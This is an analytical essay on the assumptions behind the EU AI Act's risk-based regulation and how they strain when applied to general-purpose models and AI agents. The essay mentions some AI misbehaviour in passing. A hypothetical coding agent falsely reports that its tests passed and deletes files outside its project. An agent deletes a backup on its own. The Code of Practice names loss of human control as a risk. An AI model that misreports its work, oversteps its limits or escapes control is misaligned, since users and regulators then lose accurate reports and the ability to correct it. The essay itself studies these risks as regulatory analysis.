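# The hidden assumptions of risk-based AI regulation and what happens when they fail

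## What risk-based AI regulation is and what it takes for granted

Risk-based regulation sets duties in proportion to the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators concentrate on the activities that could do the most damage and leave harmless ones largely alone. Food inspectors and bank supervisors worked this way long before anyone applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Its fullest application to AI is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere.

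Article 3 of the Act, in the wording in force since July 2026, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Safety engineers often apply such a definition by multiplying the two. If a fault strikes one use in 10,000 and costs €1,000 each time, the expected harm is ten cents per use. A fault a hundred times rarer and a hundred times costlier has the same expected harm. The Act contains no such formula, and none would work for much of what it covers, which includes discrimination and loss of privacy as well as injury. Someone has to judge how much bias or intrusion is acceptable because, as Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the law sets no numerical threshold.

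### The product safety routine

EU lawmakers took most of the Act's regulatory mechanisms from the New Legislative Framework, a common template for EU product safety laws. The laws on toys, lifts, pressure equipment, protective gear and medical devices are all based on it.

A firm that makes steam boilers, for example, first states that the boiler is for heating water up to a given pressure. Its engineers then list the hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as a weak seam or a valve that sticks. They remove what hazards they can by design, guard against those that remain with a relief valve, and warn the user about the rest. They test the boiler against limits fixed beforehand. The boiler then goes through conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. The maker does this itself for some goods, while an outside inspector, called a notified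 body, takes part for more dangerous ones. The maker then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark, sells the boiler and monitors it for faults in use.

Technical standards make the routine workable by turning a vague duty to be safe into specific requirements, such as a wall thickness in millimetres. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A product that meets such a "harmonised" standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as lawful on the points the standard covers.

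In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholar Schuett (2022) concluded that the draft law's risk management process seemed to draw on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards.

### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, and the full routine applies only to the high-risk one.

| Tier | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|
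| Prohibited (Article 5) | Social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, "nudification" apps | A ban on sale and use, in some cases with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk (Article 6) | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, testing, conformity assessment, monitoring |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they face a machine or machine-made content |
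| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | None under the Act |

A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through product law. According to the European Commission, this applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product also needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and justice.

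Teichmann interprets the tiers using a safety-regulation doctrine called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, some are tolerable once the burden of reducing them further would grossly outweigh the benefit, and some are too small to bother with. The doctrine fits the tiers well, but applying it is an interpretation, since Article 9 refers only to residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable" and doesn't specify how to judge it.

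### One tool, step by step

For example, a program might rank job applications by reading each CV and the job advertisement and returning a score from 0 to 100. The software firm that develops the program and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it under its own authority is the deployer.

**Classification (Article 6).** Annex III covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. A provider can avoid the high-risk tier by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Ranking applicants is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, so the tool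 is high-risk.

A system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this gives a provider to choose its system's tier. On any reading, though, a tier based on stated use reflects how dangerous a system is only under the **purpose assumption**, which is that a system has a stated use and can do little of consequence outside it.

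**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must now identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the tool in its intended use. It must estimate how serious the risks are, both in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider must also add any risks that later experience reveals, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

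A competent team could draft much of the list of risks for a ranking tool in a few days. If the tool learned from past hiring decisions, it may mark women down where past recruiters did. It may also score applicants lower for a career gap caused by illness, or misread a two-column CV and lose half of someone's work history. An employer might misuse the tool by rejecting everyone below 60 points without reading their applications, or by running it on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. Schuett suggests using incident databases, published taxonomies of harm and scenario analysis to find more risks. The provider then works through the remedies much as the boiler maker did, improving the design where feasible, adding safeguards where risk remains, and giving the employer information and training.

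The duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For those risks, protection depends on the provider's list of hazards, because a hazard that nobody wrote down leads to no redesign, test or warning. The duty therefore rests on the **foreseeability assumption**, which is that a provider can list in advance the main ways a system may fail or be misused. The assumption is limited to the main ways because lawmakers allowed for some surprises when they told providers to feed later experience back into the process. If most hazards were surprises, however, the process would give little protection at the start.

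**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter overseeing it must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its scores, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, as something the recruiter should stay aware of. Under Article 26, the employer must assign this oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

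In practice, the provider might show the reasons behind each score and let the recruiter move a candidate up the list. These features protect applicants if recruiters use them well, and experiments can test whether they do. The **oversight assumption** is that a person can follow what a system does, notice errors and stop them in time.

**Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider states the level in the instructions, so an employer can see, for example, how often the ranking agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters. The tool must also withstand errors and deliberate manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV meant to raise its score. To check that the tool meets these requirements, the provider relies on pre-release tests, which it runs before offering the system to users. Article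 9 requires such tests, against metrics and probability thresholds the provider has set in advance.

**Conformity assessment (Article 43).** For hiring tools, as for most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance through a procedure called "internal control", without a notified body. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and enters the tool in a public EU database. It must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

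Accuracy figures and conformity assessment both rest on the **prior-assessment assumption** that checks made before release show how a system will behave afterwards. An employer who buys the tool in March relies on measurements from the previous autumn. Self-assessment raises a separate concern about the assessor's honesty and competence, but even a scrupulous outside inspector would have to make the same assumption.

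**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The employer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and report problems. Serious incidents, which include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, must be reported to the authorities within 15 days, and the most serious must be reported sooner.

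Monitoring is meant to catch what the earlier steps miss, but it relies on the same four assumptions. The provider writes the monitoring plan before the sale, as part of the technical documentation, so it has to guess in advance what to look for. Much of the data comes from the deployer, in this case the employer, whose staff have to notice when something goes wrong. This is difficult in hiring because the employer sees how the people it hired turn out but learns almost nothing about the applicants ranked at the bottom. It won't discover that the tool ranked a good applicant too low unless someone reviews a sample of the rejected applicants.

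### Why this suited software built for one task

The four assumptions were sensible for a program like this one, because what it can do is nearly the same as what it is meant to do. A ranking tool turns a CV and a job advertisement into a number. It cannot send messages, write code or give medical advice, so an employer can misuse the number but cannot do much else with the tool.

The fixed form of input and output also makes problems easier to foresee. Engineers can go through the kinds of CV the tool will receive (short, foreign, badly scanned, full of gaps) and consider how it would handle each. They will miss some, but they know roughly what range of inputs to check.

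For testing, the support is statistical. Suppose the provider tries the tool on 2,000 applications and finds that it misjudges 10 percent of them. If those applications are a random sample of the ones it will meet later, and if the tool itself does not change, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points either way. The two conditions carry the whole result. A wave of CVs written by chatbots would break the condition about the sample, and a software update would break the one about the tool. The rule on substantial modifications deals with some updates. Against a change in the applicants, the provider has only monitoring and whatever it thought of beforehand.

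Oversight is plausible because the recruiter has time to check each score. The tool produces one score per applicant, and the recruiter can compare it with the CV before anyone has to send a rejection letter.

None of this holds perfectly even for boilers, which can corrode or be installed badly. Lawmakers only needed failures to be rare and visible enough for monitoring and repair to keep up.

### General-purpose models and agents

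A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks competently and that developers can build into many products. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no chapter on these models. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added one during the negotiations. The two sides started with very different positions. Schuett recorded in 2022 that two Council presidencies wanted to extend Article 9 to general-purpose systems, while some amendments before Parliament would have removed such systems from the law entirely.

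The compromise left the Act with two ways of classifying AI. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It adds a further category for the most advanced models, systemic risk, which is large-scale risk that is specific to their high-impact capabilities and can spread through the many products built on them.

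An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, such as a browser or an email account, with limited human direction. The Act's broad definition of an AI system covers agents, but the Act does not define them separately.

An employer might instead replace the ranking tool with an agent built on a general-purpose model and tell it to fill a vacancy. The agent reads the CVs, looks the applicants up online, writes to some of them and books interviews. With the same abilities, it could draft a contract or search the payroll records. If its provider sells it as an office assistant, its stated purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. No team could list the hazards of every sequence of actions it might take. A test covers only a few of those sequences, and the agent's later behaviour depends on web pages and tools it has not yet encountered. It may also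 take a hundred steps while the recruiter is at lunch. Under Article 25, an employer who turns a general assistant into a hiring tool can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties, without having built the model or being able to inspect it.

### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and much of the rest since 2 August 2026. A new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

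The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Omnibus, the European Union blames late standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Unlike a boiler maker, who has specifications in millimetres, a firm selling a ranking tool still has no harmonised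 standard for acceptable risk or appropriate accuracy.

That firm has until December 2027 to comply. Until then, nobody can observe how these duties work for hiring tools under the Act, so evidence about the four assumptions has to come from experiments, incidents and older regimes such as medical device regulation.

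## What the legal texts say about purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the AI Act, a provider is responsible for the use it intends and for the misuse it could reasonably have expected. Article 3 defines both, and how far the provider has to look for possible misuse depends on small details of their wording.

The intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". If a firm sells a CV-ranking tool for office jobs in Germany and specifies that a recruiter checks every score, an employer who uses it for other kinds of jobs, in another country or without those checks is using it outside its intended purpose.

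Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Lawmakers added "including other AI systems" to the Commission's 2021 wording on such interaction. The definition clearly covers an employer whose scheduling agent reads a CV-scoring tool's results and rejects low scorers without asking anyone. It probably doesn't cover a burglar who feeds stolen CVs into the tool to find well-paid households.

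Article 9 requires the provider to document hazards and remedies in a risk file, which leaves out misuse like the burglar's. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the provider need only consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks until monitoring data reveal others. The 2021 proposal that Schuett analysed required providers to identify all "known and foreseeable" risks, and the word "reasonably" was added to that step later.

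Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup. Lawmakers expected some risk to remain even after a provider had met every other requirement, and Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce that risk. No other pre-sale requirement does this, so a hazard that a careful provider could not have foreseen reaches the market without a safeguard designed for it.

The drafting is also loose about misuse. Providers must adopt measures against the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)", which concerns intended use. Misuse appears only in point (b), on estimating risks. A literal reading would let a provider estimate the risk of misuse and then do nothing about it. Article 9(5) makes that reading hard to defend, because it requires an acceptable overall residual risk and refers to the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. A court would probably decide that the measures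 must cover misuse too, but a reluctant provider could cite the reference to point (a) to argue otherwise.

Some limit of this kind is reasonable. Without one, a provider could never finish its risk file and would be responsible for every misuse a criminal could invent. The limit suits the ranking tool because so few uses fall outside it. It works poorly for a general assistant because almost any misuse is foreseeable in outline (people will use it to deceive, snoop and break into things), so the provider has no clear point at which to stop adding risks to the file.

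### How much depends on the stated purpose

The intended purpose decides more than a system's tier. Provisions throughout the high-risk chapter, and several definitions, refer back to it.

| Provision | What depends on the intended purpose |
|---|---|
| Article 3(18) | The meaning of "performance", which is the ability to achieve the purpose |
| Article 3(23) | Whether a later change counts as a substantial modification |
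| Article 9(6) and (8) | What tests have to show, and the metrics and thresholds for them |
| Article 10(3) | Which training and testing data are relevant and representative enough |
| Article 26(4) and (6) | Which input data a deployer may use, and how long it keeps the logs |

A provider that states a narrow purpose therefore also narrows its tests and data. This is fair for a tool that has almost no other use. For a system with wide abilities, the tests may cover only a small part of what customers do with it, even if it passes them all.

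The deployer's duties have a similar gap. Under Article 26(5), an employer must suspend use of a tool and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the tool according to its instructions presents a risk. This early warning duty does not fit an employer that departs from the instructions, though that employer has already broken another rule. It must still report a serious incident, but by then the harm has happened.

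Even the procedure for updating the law depends on purpose. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without new legislation, but under Article 7 the systems must be intended for one of the eight areas already listed. The Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, but it cannot add a system for its autonomy alone. Adding a dangerous use in a ninth area would require new legislation.

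In July 2026 lawmakers made one more high-risk category depend partly on the provider's own statement. An AI component of a regulated product can fall into the high-risk tier if it has a safety function. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its explanatory preface that the provider determines whether safety is the component's purpose. Under the new Article 6(1b), a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider gives it.

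### How general-purpose models entered a law about uses

In 2022, the French and Czech presidencies of the Council tried to bring general-purpose systems into the Commission's proposal. They defined such a system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, generating video or answering questions. This definition kept the concept of intended purpose by treating generality as the purpose. According to Schuett, the Czech text would also have had the Commission adapt the high-risk requirements to these systems through later rules, taking account of technical feasibility.

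OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. The final Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Providers must document their models and give information to firms that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply however the model is used, but the risk tier of a chatbot built on it still depends on the chatbot's intended purpose.

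Boine and Rolnick argued early, in a 2023 paper, that general-purpose systems fit poorly into the Act; the paper's title compares them to a square peg in a round hole. Product safety law starts from a product's purpose, and these systems have no particular purpose. Ebers makes a wider criticism in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. In his view, lawmakers fixed the categories in advance, on thin empirical evidence and without properly weighing risks against benefits. He thinks the authorities can correct much of this with the tools the Act gives them.

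Ebers's criticism would apply even to a law that covered only CV rankers, and better evidence could answer it. The mismatch that Boine and Rolnick describe is harder to fix. Guidelines can interpret a provider's stated purpose, but it is less clear that they can supply one when the provider has stated none.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and it published a draft on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have an authority look at everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, usage policies, advertisements and technical documentation. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the authority would treat those uses as part of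 the system's purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly where its capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

An exclusion that appears only in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category. Suppose a vendor's terms forbid using its office assistant for recruitment, but its website carries a testimonial from a personnel manager who shortlists candidates with it. The draft would classify the assistant as high-risk because the website promotes the use that the terms forbid.

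This rules out the easiest way to avoid the tier, which was to describe a system vaguely and hope that nobody would call it a hiring tool. But a vendor that clearly and coherently excludes hiring in every document has met the draft's test for keeping its assistant out of the tier, even though the assistant can still rank CVs as well as it did before. The draft's general principles cover how the vendor describes the system's limits and do not require it to block the excluded use.

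The draft also addresses the argument that a system is harmless because a person makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not change a system's class, because Article 14 already requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure human oversight. Without this rule, nearly every provider could avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to the process, even if that person never corrected anything.

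Freshfields, another law firm, notes that human involvement may still support the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, because it can help show that the system does not materially influence a decision. A program that only sorts applications by date before a recruiter reads them might qualify. All four grounds for the exemption refer to what the system "is intended" to do, so this assessment too starts with the provider's account of the purpose. The provider must document that account before the sale and register the system, and authorities can demand to see the documentation.

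The rule on complex systems may be the most important one for AI agents. Freshfields reports that under the draft, authorities must assess a group of agents as a whole if they share a combined purpose or their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider therefore cannot leave the high-risk tier by splitting its software into agents whose tasks each look minor, such as one that summarises CVs for an employer, another that checks employment dates and a third that drafts a shortlist.

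The Commission extended its consultation on the draft guidelines to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. No final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it would need to document its reasons.

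### Who fixes the purpose of a general system

Some practising lawyers read the Act differently. They think a general assistant has no high-risk purpose until a user gives it one, and that the user then takes on the resulting duties. Article 25 gives this reading some support, since under it a deployer that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the new provider.

The definitions support the Commission's position, however. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider", and a customer can only modify a purpose that already exists. If a vendor has presented its assistant as suitable for any office task, an employer that uses it to rank applicants has arguably not modified its intended purpose.

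If the employer counts as the provider, it has to compile the risk file, run the tests and sign the declaration of conformity. A firm with fifty staff can do little of that for a model it did not build. On the Commission's reading, whether the employer counts as the provider depends on how the vendor presented the assistant.

| How the vendor presents the assistant | Class at sale | Provider once an employer uses it for hiring | Vendor's duty to help the employer |
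|---|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk | Vendor | Full duties of a provider |
| Hiring excluded in the terms but promoted in advertising | High-risk | Vendor | Full duties of a provider |
| For a narrow low-risk task, with no mention of conversion | Not high-risk | Employer | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| Conversion to any high-risk use clearly ruled out everywhere | Not high-risk | Employer | None under Article 25(2) |

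The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2), which governs the last two rows. The original provider stops being the provider of the converted system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. This cooperation now explicitly includes handing over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. An employer would need all of this to compile a risk file for somebody else's system.

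Lawmakers kept an exception that removes much of the benefit of the vendor's duty to cooperate and share documents. The duty does not apply if the vendor has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can thus keep the vendor's system out of the high-risk tier and free the vendor from helping anyone who converts it anyway. The exception is reasonable, since a firm should not have to assist a use it has forbidden. But the people whose applications the system ranks had no part in that decision, and their protection then depends on a new provider that may know very little about the system.

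Article 25(4) may partly limit the effect of the exception in paragraph 2, but it is unclear how the two provisions fit together. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system or model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which does not apply to uses such as hiring until December 2027.

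### A ban that does not depend on stated purpose

The new ban on "nudification" apps shows that lawmakers can write a rule that does not rely on the provider's description. The amended Article 5 prohibits selling an AI system whose intended purpose is to produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits selling a system whose design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider has not installed adequate safeguards.

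An image generator sold for holiday cards can therefore break the law. Its provider must take reasonable steps to prevent the output and to correct misuse that it observes or others report. Examples from the European Parliament and Council include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

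This rule drops the purpose assumption but keeps the foreseeability assumption. It works because lawmakers could name the harmful output in advance. A provider can test its own system by trying to make it generate such an image. A comparable test would be much harder to write for an agent that might cause harm through a series of individually ordinary actions.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

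For the most capable models, lawmakers gave up purpose as a criterion altogether. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the systemic-risk rules, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, meaning basic arithmetic steps. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and is over the line. With half the data it would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ and be under it. Whether customers use the model to write poems or to run power stations makes no difference.

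Compute is a rough proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The Commission can therefore change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can do this. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory to that chapter must examine:

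- **Weapons.** The model makes it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, or in high-stakes decisions.

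Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, analyse each one, and judge whether it is acceptable using criteria they set beforehand. They start this work during development and complete a full assessment before release. Afterwards, they monitor the model, update their reports and report incidents. They send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

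The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a provider assigns responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study finds that the greatest need is to clarify how providers define and allocate these responsibilities, which suggests that deciding who answers for a risk is not simple even within one firm.

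A provider that follows the Code has less legal security than a boiler maker that follows a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. But the Act's own duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

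This regime drops the assumption about purpose but relies more on other assumptions. The Act's definition of systemic risk still refers to "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and the four named risks are a forecast of what might go wrong. Providers also rely heavily on pre-release tests, because they cannot cite a limited intended use as a reason to expect limited harm.

### Does the Act assume a fixed product?

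Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, writing about AI agents, argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a regulated system is bounded, that its risks are stable, and that everyone involved has a clear role. An agent that picks its own tools, meets new situations every day and runs on another company's model fits none of these assumptions.

The EU AI Act accounts for risks that change over time. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, with regular review and updating. Article 72 requires providers to collect data after the sale, including, where relevant, on how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Act's definition of an AI system also recognizes that a system can adapt after deployment.

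The reply largely succeeds on stable risks. A provider that compiled its file once and never reviewed it would be breaking the law. How much the review achieves will depend on the monitoring plan, and the Omnibus loosened the rules for these plans. The Commission was to prescribe a common template. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European Parliament and Council justify the change on the grounds that it gives providers flexibility.

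The reply does not address the claim about bounded systems. A provider can review its system every week and still measure it against the same stated purpose. If an agent sold for booking travel starts negotiating contracts, monitoring may reveal it, but the provider then has to decide whether this is misuse, a new purpose or a fault. Each answer leads to different duties, and the intended purpose is not much help in choosing between them.

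The amended Article 25(2) only partly supports the critique's claim that the law assumes clear roles. Lawmakers recognised that responsibility can move from one company to another and specified what has to move with it, but they still assumed that one provider replaces another at an identifiable moment. The use of an agent may change without any such moment when its behaviour depends on a model maker, a software firm, several tool suppliers and an employer's instructions. The critique is therefore strongest on boundaries, good on roles and weak on change over time.

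### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Its main category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring and lending. A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and, if it is, plan for risks and provide human supervision. The law relies on the same assumptions as the EU's high-risk tier, with the area of use largely taking the place of the intended purpose. Separate safety duties apply to systems above a threshold of training compute, so the Korean law also classifies AI in two ways.

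Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, covered systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its original start date of 1 February 2026 before any of its duties applied. The bill combined the assumptions about purpose and foreseeability in a single duty, which required developers to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Companies using such a system had to assess its impact every year, which allowed for change over time, but the developer's duty of care covered only the uses it had intended or agreed to.

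## Arguments from theory about prediction and testing

Lawmakers can repair a loose cross-reference or add a missing duty, but some critics argue that no redrafting would be enough for AI agents, because the law's assumptions fail for them in principle. Federico Faroldi, who directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia, makes this case in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026). He argues that product-style risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose likelihood and severity assessors can work out. He thinks general agents meet none of these conditions, and that better data or more careful testing would not change that.

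### Why a general agent resists hazard analysis

People value a general agent because it does whatever they ask. Its provider could declare its purpose to be "helping users", but no engineer can derive a list of hazards from that. A boiler maker, by contrast, knows to check the seams and valves because a boiler's purpose is "heating water up to a given pressure". A narrower purpose for the agent, such as "booking business travel", would guide the analysis but misdescribe a product that customers also use for contracts and payroll.

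This is a good argument against the purpose assumption, but it doesn't rule out hazard analysis, because an engineer can start from what the agent can access instead of its intended purpose. An agent with access to an email account and payroll records can leak salaries or email the wrong people, whatever its provider says it is for. However, the list of hazards grows with every tool a customer connects.

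Faroldi's next argument is that agents chain actions in sequences no developer anticipated. He points out that people can misuse a coffee machine in only a few ways, while a coding agent can do nearly anything a computer can. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. Faroldi's earlier lecture slides, *A(G)I and Risk* (2024), defined an "agential" system as one that may find new means to an end, adopt unexpected intermediate goals and even pursue a new final goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim, that only the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. This claim still supports Faroldi's argument, because new means alone produce sequences no developer anticipated.

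But endless sequences do not imply endless kinds of harm. A publisher's lawyer can name the main dangers in a manuscript, such as libel and breach of copyright, even though an author can write any sentence. The foreseeability assumption requires only that providers can foresee the main ways a system may fail, and for almost any office agent they can list leaked data, unauthorised payments and deleted files. They cannot say which sequences lead to these failures, so they can list the risks in a risk file but have little idea which tests to run for each one.

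Faroldi also argues that an agent can change the odds of harm by acting. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free disk space. A week later it overwrites the accounts by mistake. Restoring them from the backup would have taken an hour, but now a year's records are lost. The provider's estimate of the severity was correct until the agent deleted the backup. However, self-driving cars also affect the traffic around them, and researchers can still measure their crash rates. The argument is strongest where an agent keeps changing its surroundings in ways that earlier data do not reflect.

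### Two measures for bounded agents

Faroldi still accepts some measurement. He proposes two ways to redefine risk for an agent in a sufficiently constrained setting, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment. Both treat risk as a joint property of the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and the environment it acts in, so the same agent can be safe in one environment and dangerous in another.

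One measure is the expected gap between the best possible behaviour and the agent's actual behaviour. If $U$ scores how good a whole course of action is, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $E$ the environment, then one can write it as

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^*, E] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi, E].$$

For example, $U$ might be 1 if a coding agent repairs a fault without breaking anything else, and 0 otherwise. If the best policy would succeed in 95 percent of cases and the agent succeeds in 80 percent, the risk is 0.15.

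The other measure adds up the probabilities that the agent will violate certain constraints, such as a ban on deceiving the user or on entering certain states. With a weight $s_i$ for the seriousness of breaking rule $i$, it becomes

$$R_{\text{rules}} = \sum_i s_i \, P(\text{the agent breaks rule } i \mid \pi, E).$$

Suppose the coding agent deletes files outside its project in one run out of 10,000 and falsely reports that its tests passed in one run out of 100. If the deletion has a weight of 100 and the false report a weight of 1, each contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.02. The weights are a judgement, like any comparison of different harms.

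Both measures require a closed setting. To calculate the gap, an evaluator must know the best policy, and nobody knows the best way to carry out an instruction like "sort out my finances" for every person who might give it. The rule-based measure requires less knowledge, because people can write a rule against deception without knowing where the agent will work. But they must also estimate the probability that the agent will break the rule, which requires observing runs that represent future runs, and they cannot do that in an open setting.

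### Risk, uncertainty and the foreseeability assumption

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can measure the probabilities, from "uncertainty", where they cannot. One of his examples of risk was a champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what share will, and so can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. People have no such experience to draw on when a business decision resembles no earlier one.

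The AI Act's definition of risk includes a probability. That fits the champagne maker's situation and also the CV-ranking tool, which handles thousands of similar documents. A provider listing the hazards of a new kind of agent is often closer to Knight's other case. The provider may be able to name a hazard but have no basis for estimating its probability, and it cannot assign a probability to a hazard nobody has thought of.

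Many decision theorists dislike Knight's distinction because a person can always say at what odds they would bet on an event. They are right about that, so a provider could fill its risk file with such numbers, but an authority would have trouble checking them. If one provider puts the chance of a serious data leak at 1 percent and its competitor puts it at 0.01 percent, and neither has relevant experience, the authority cannot tell which product is safer.

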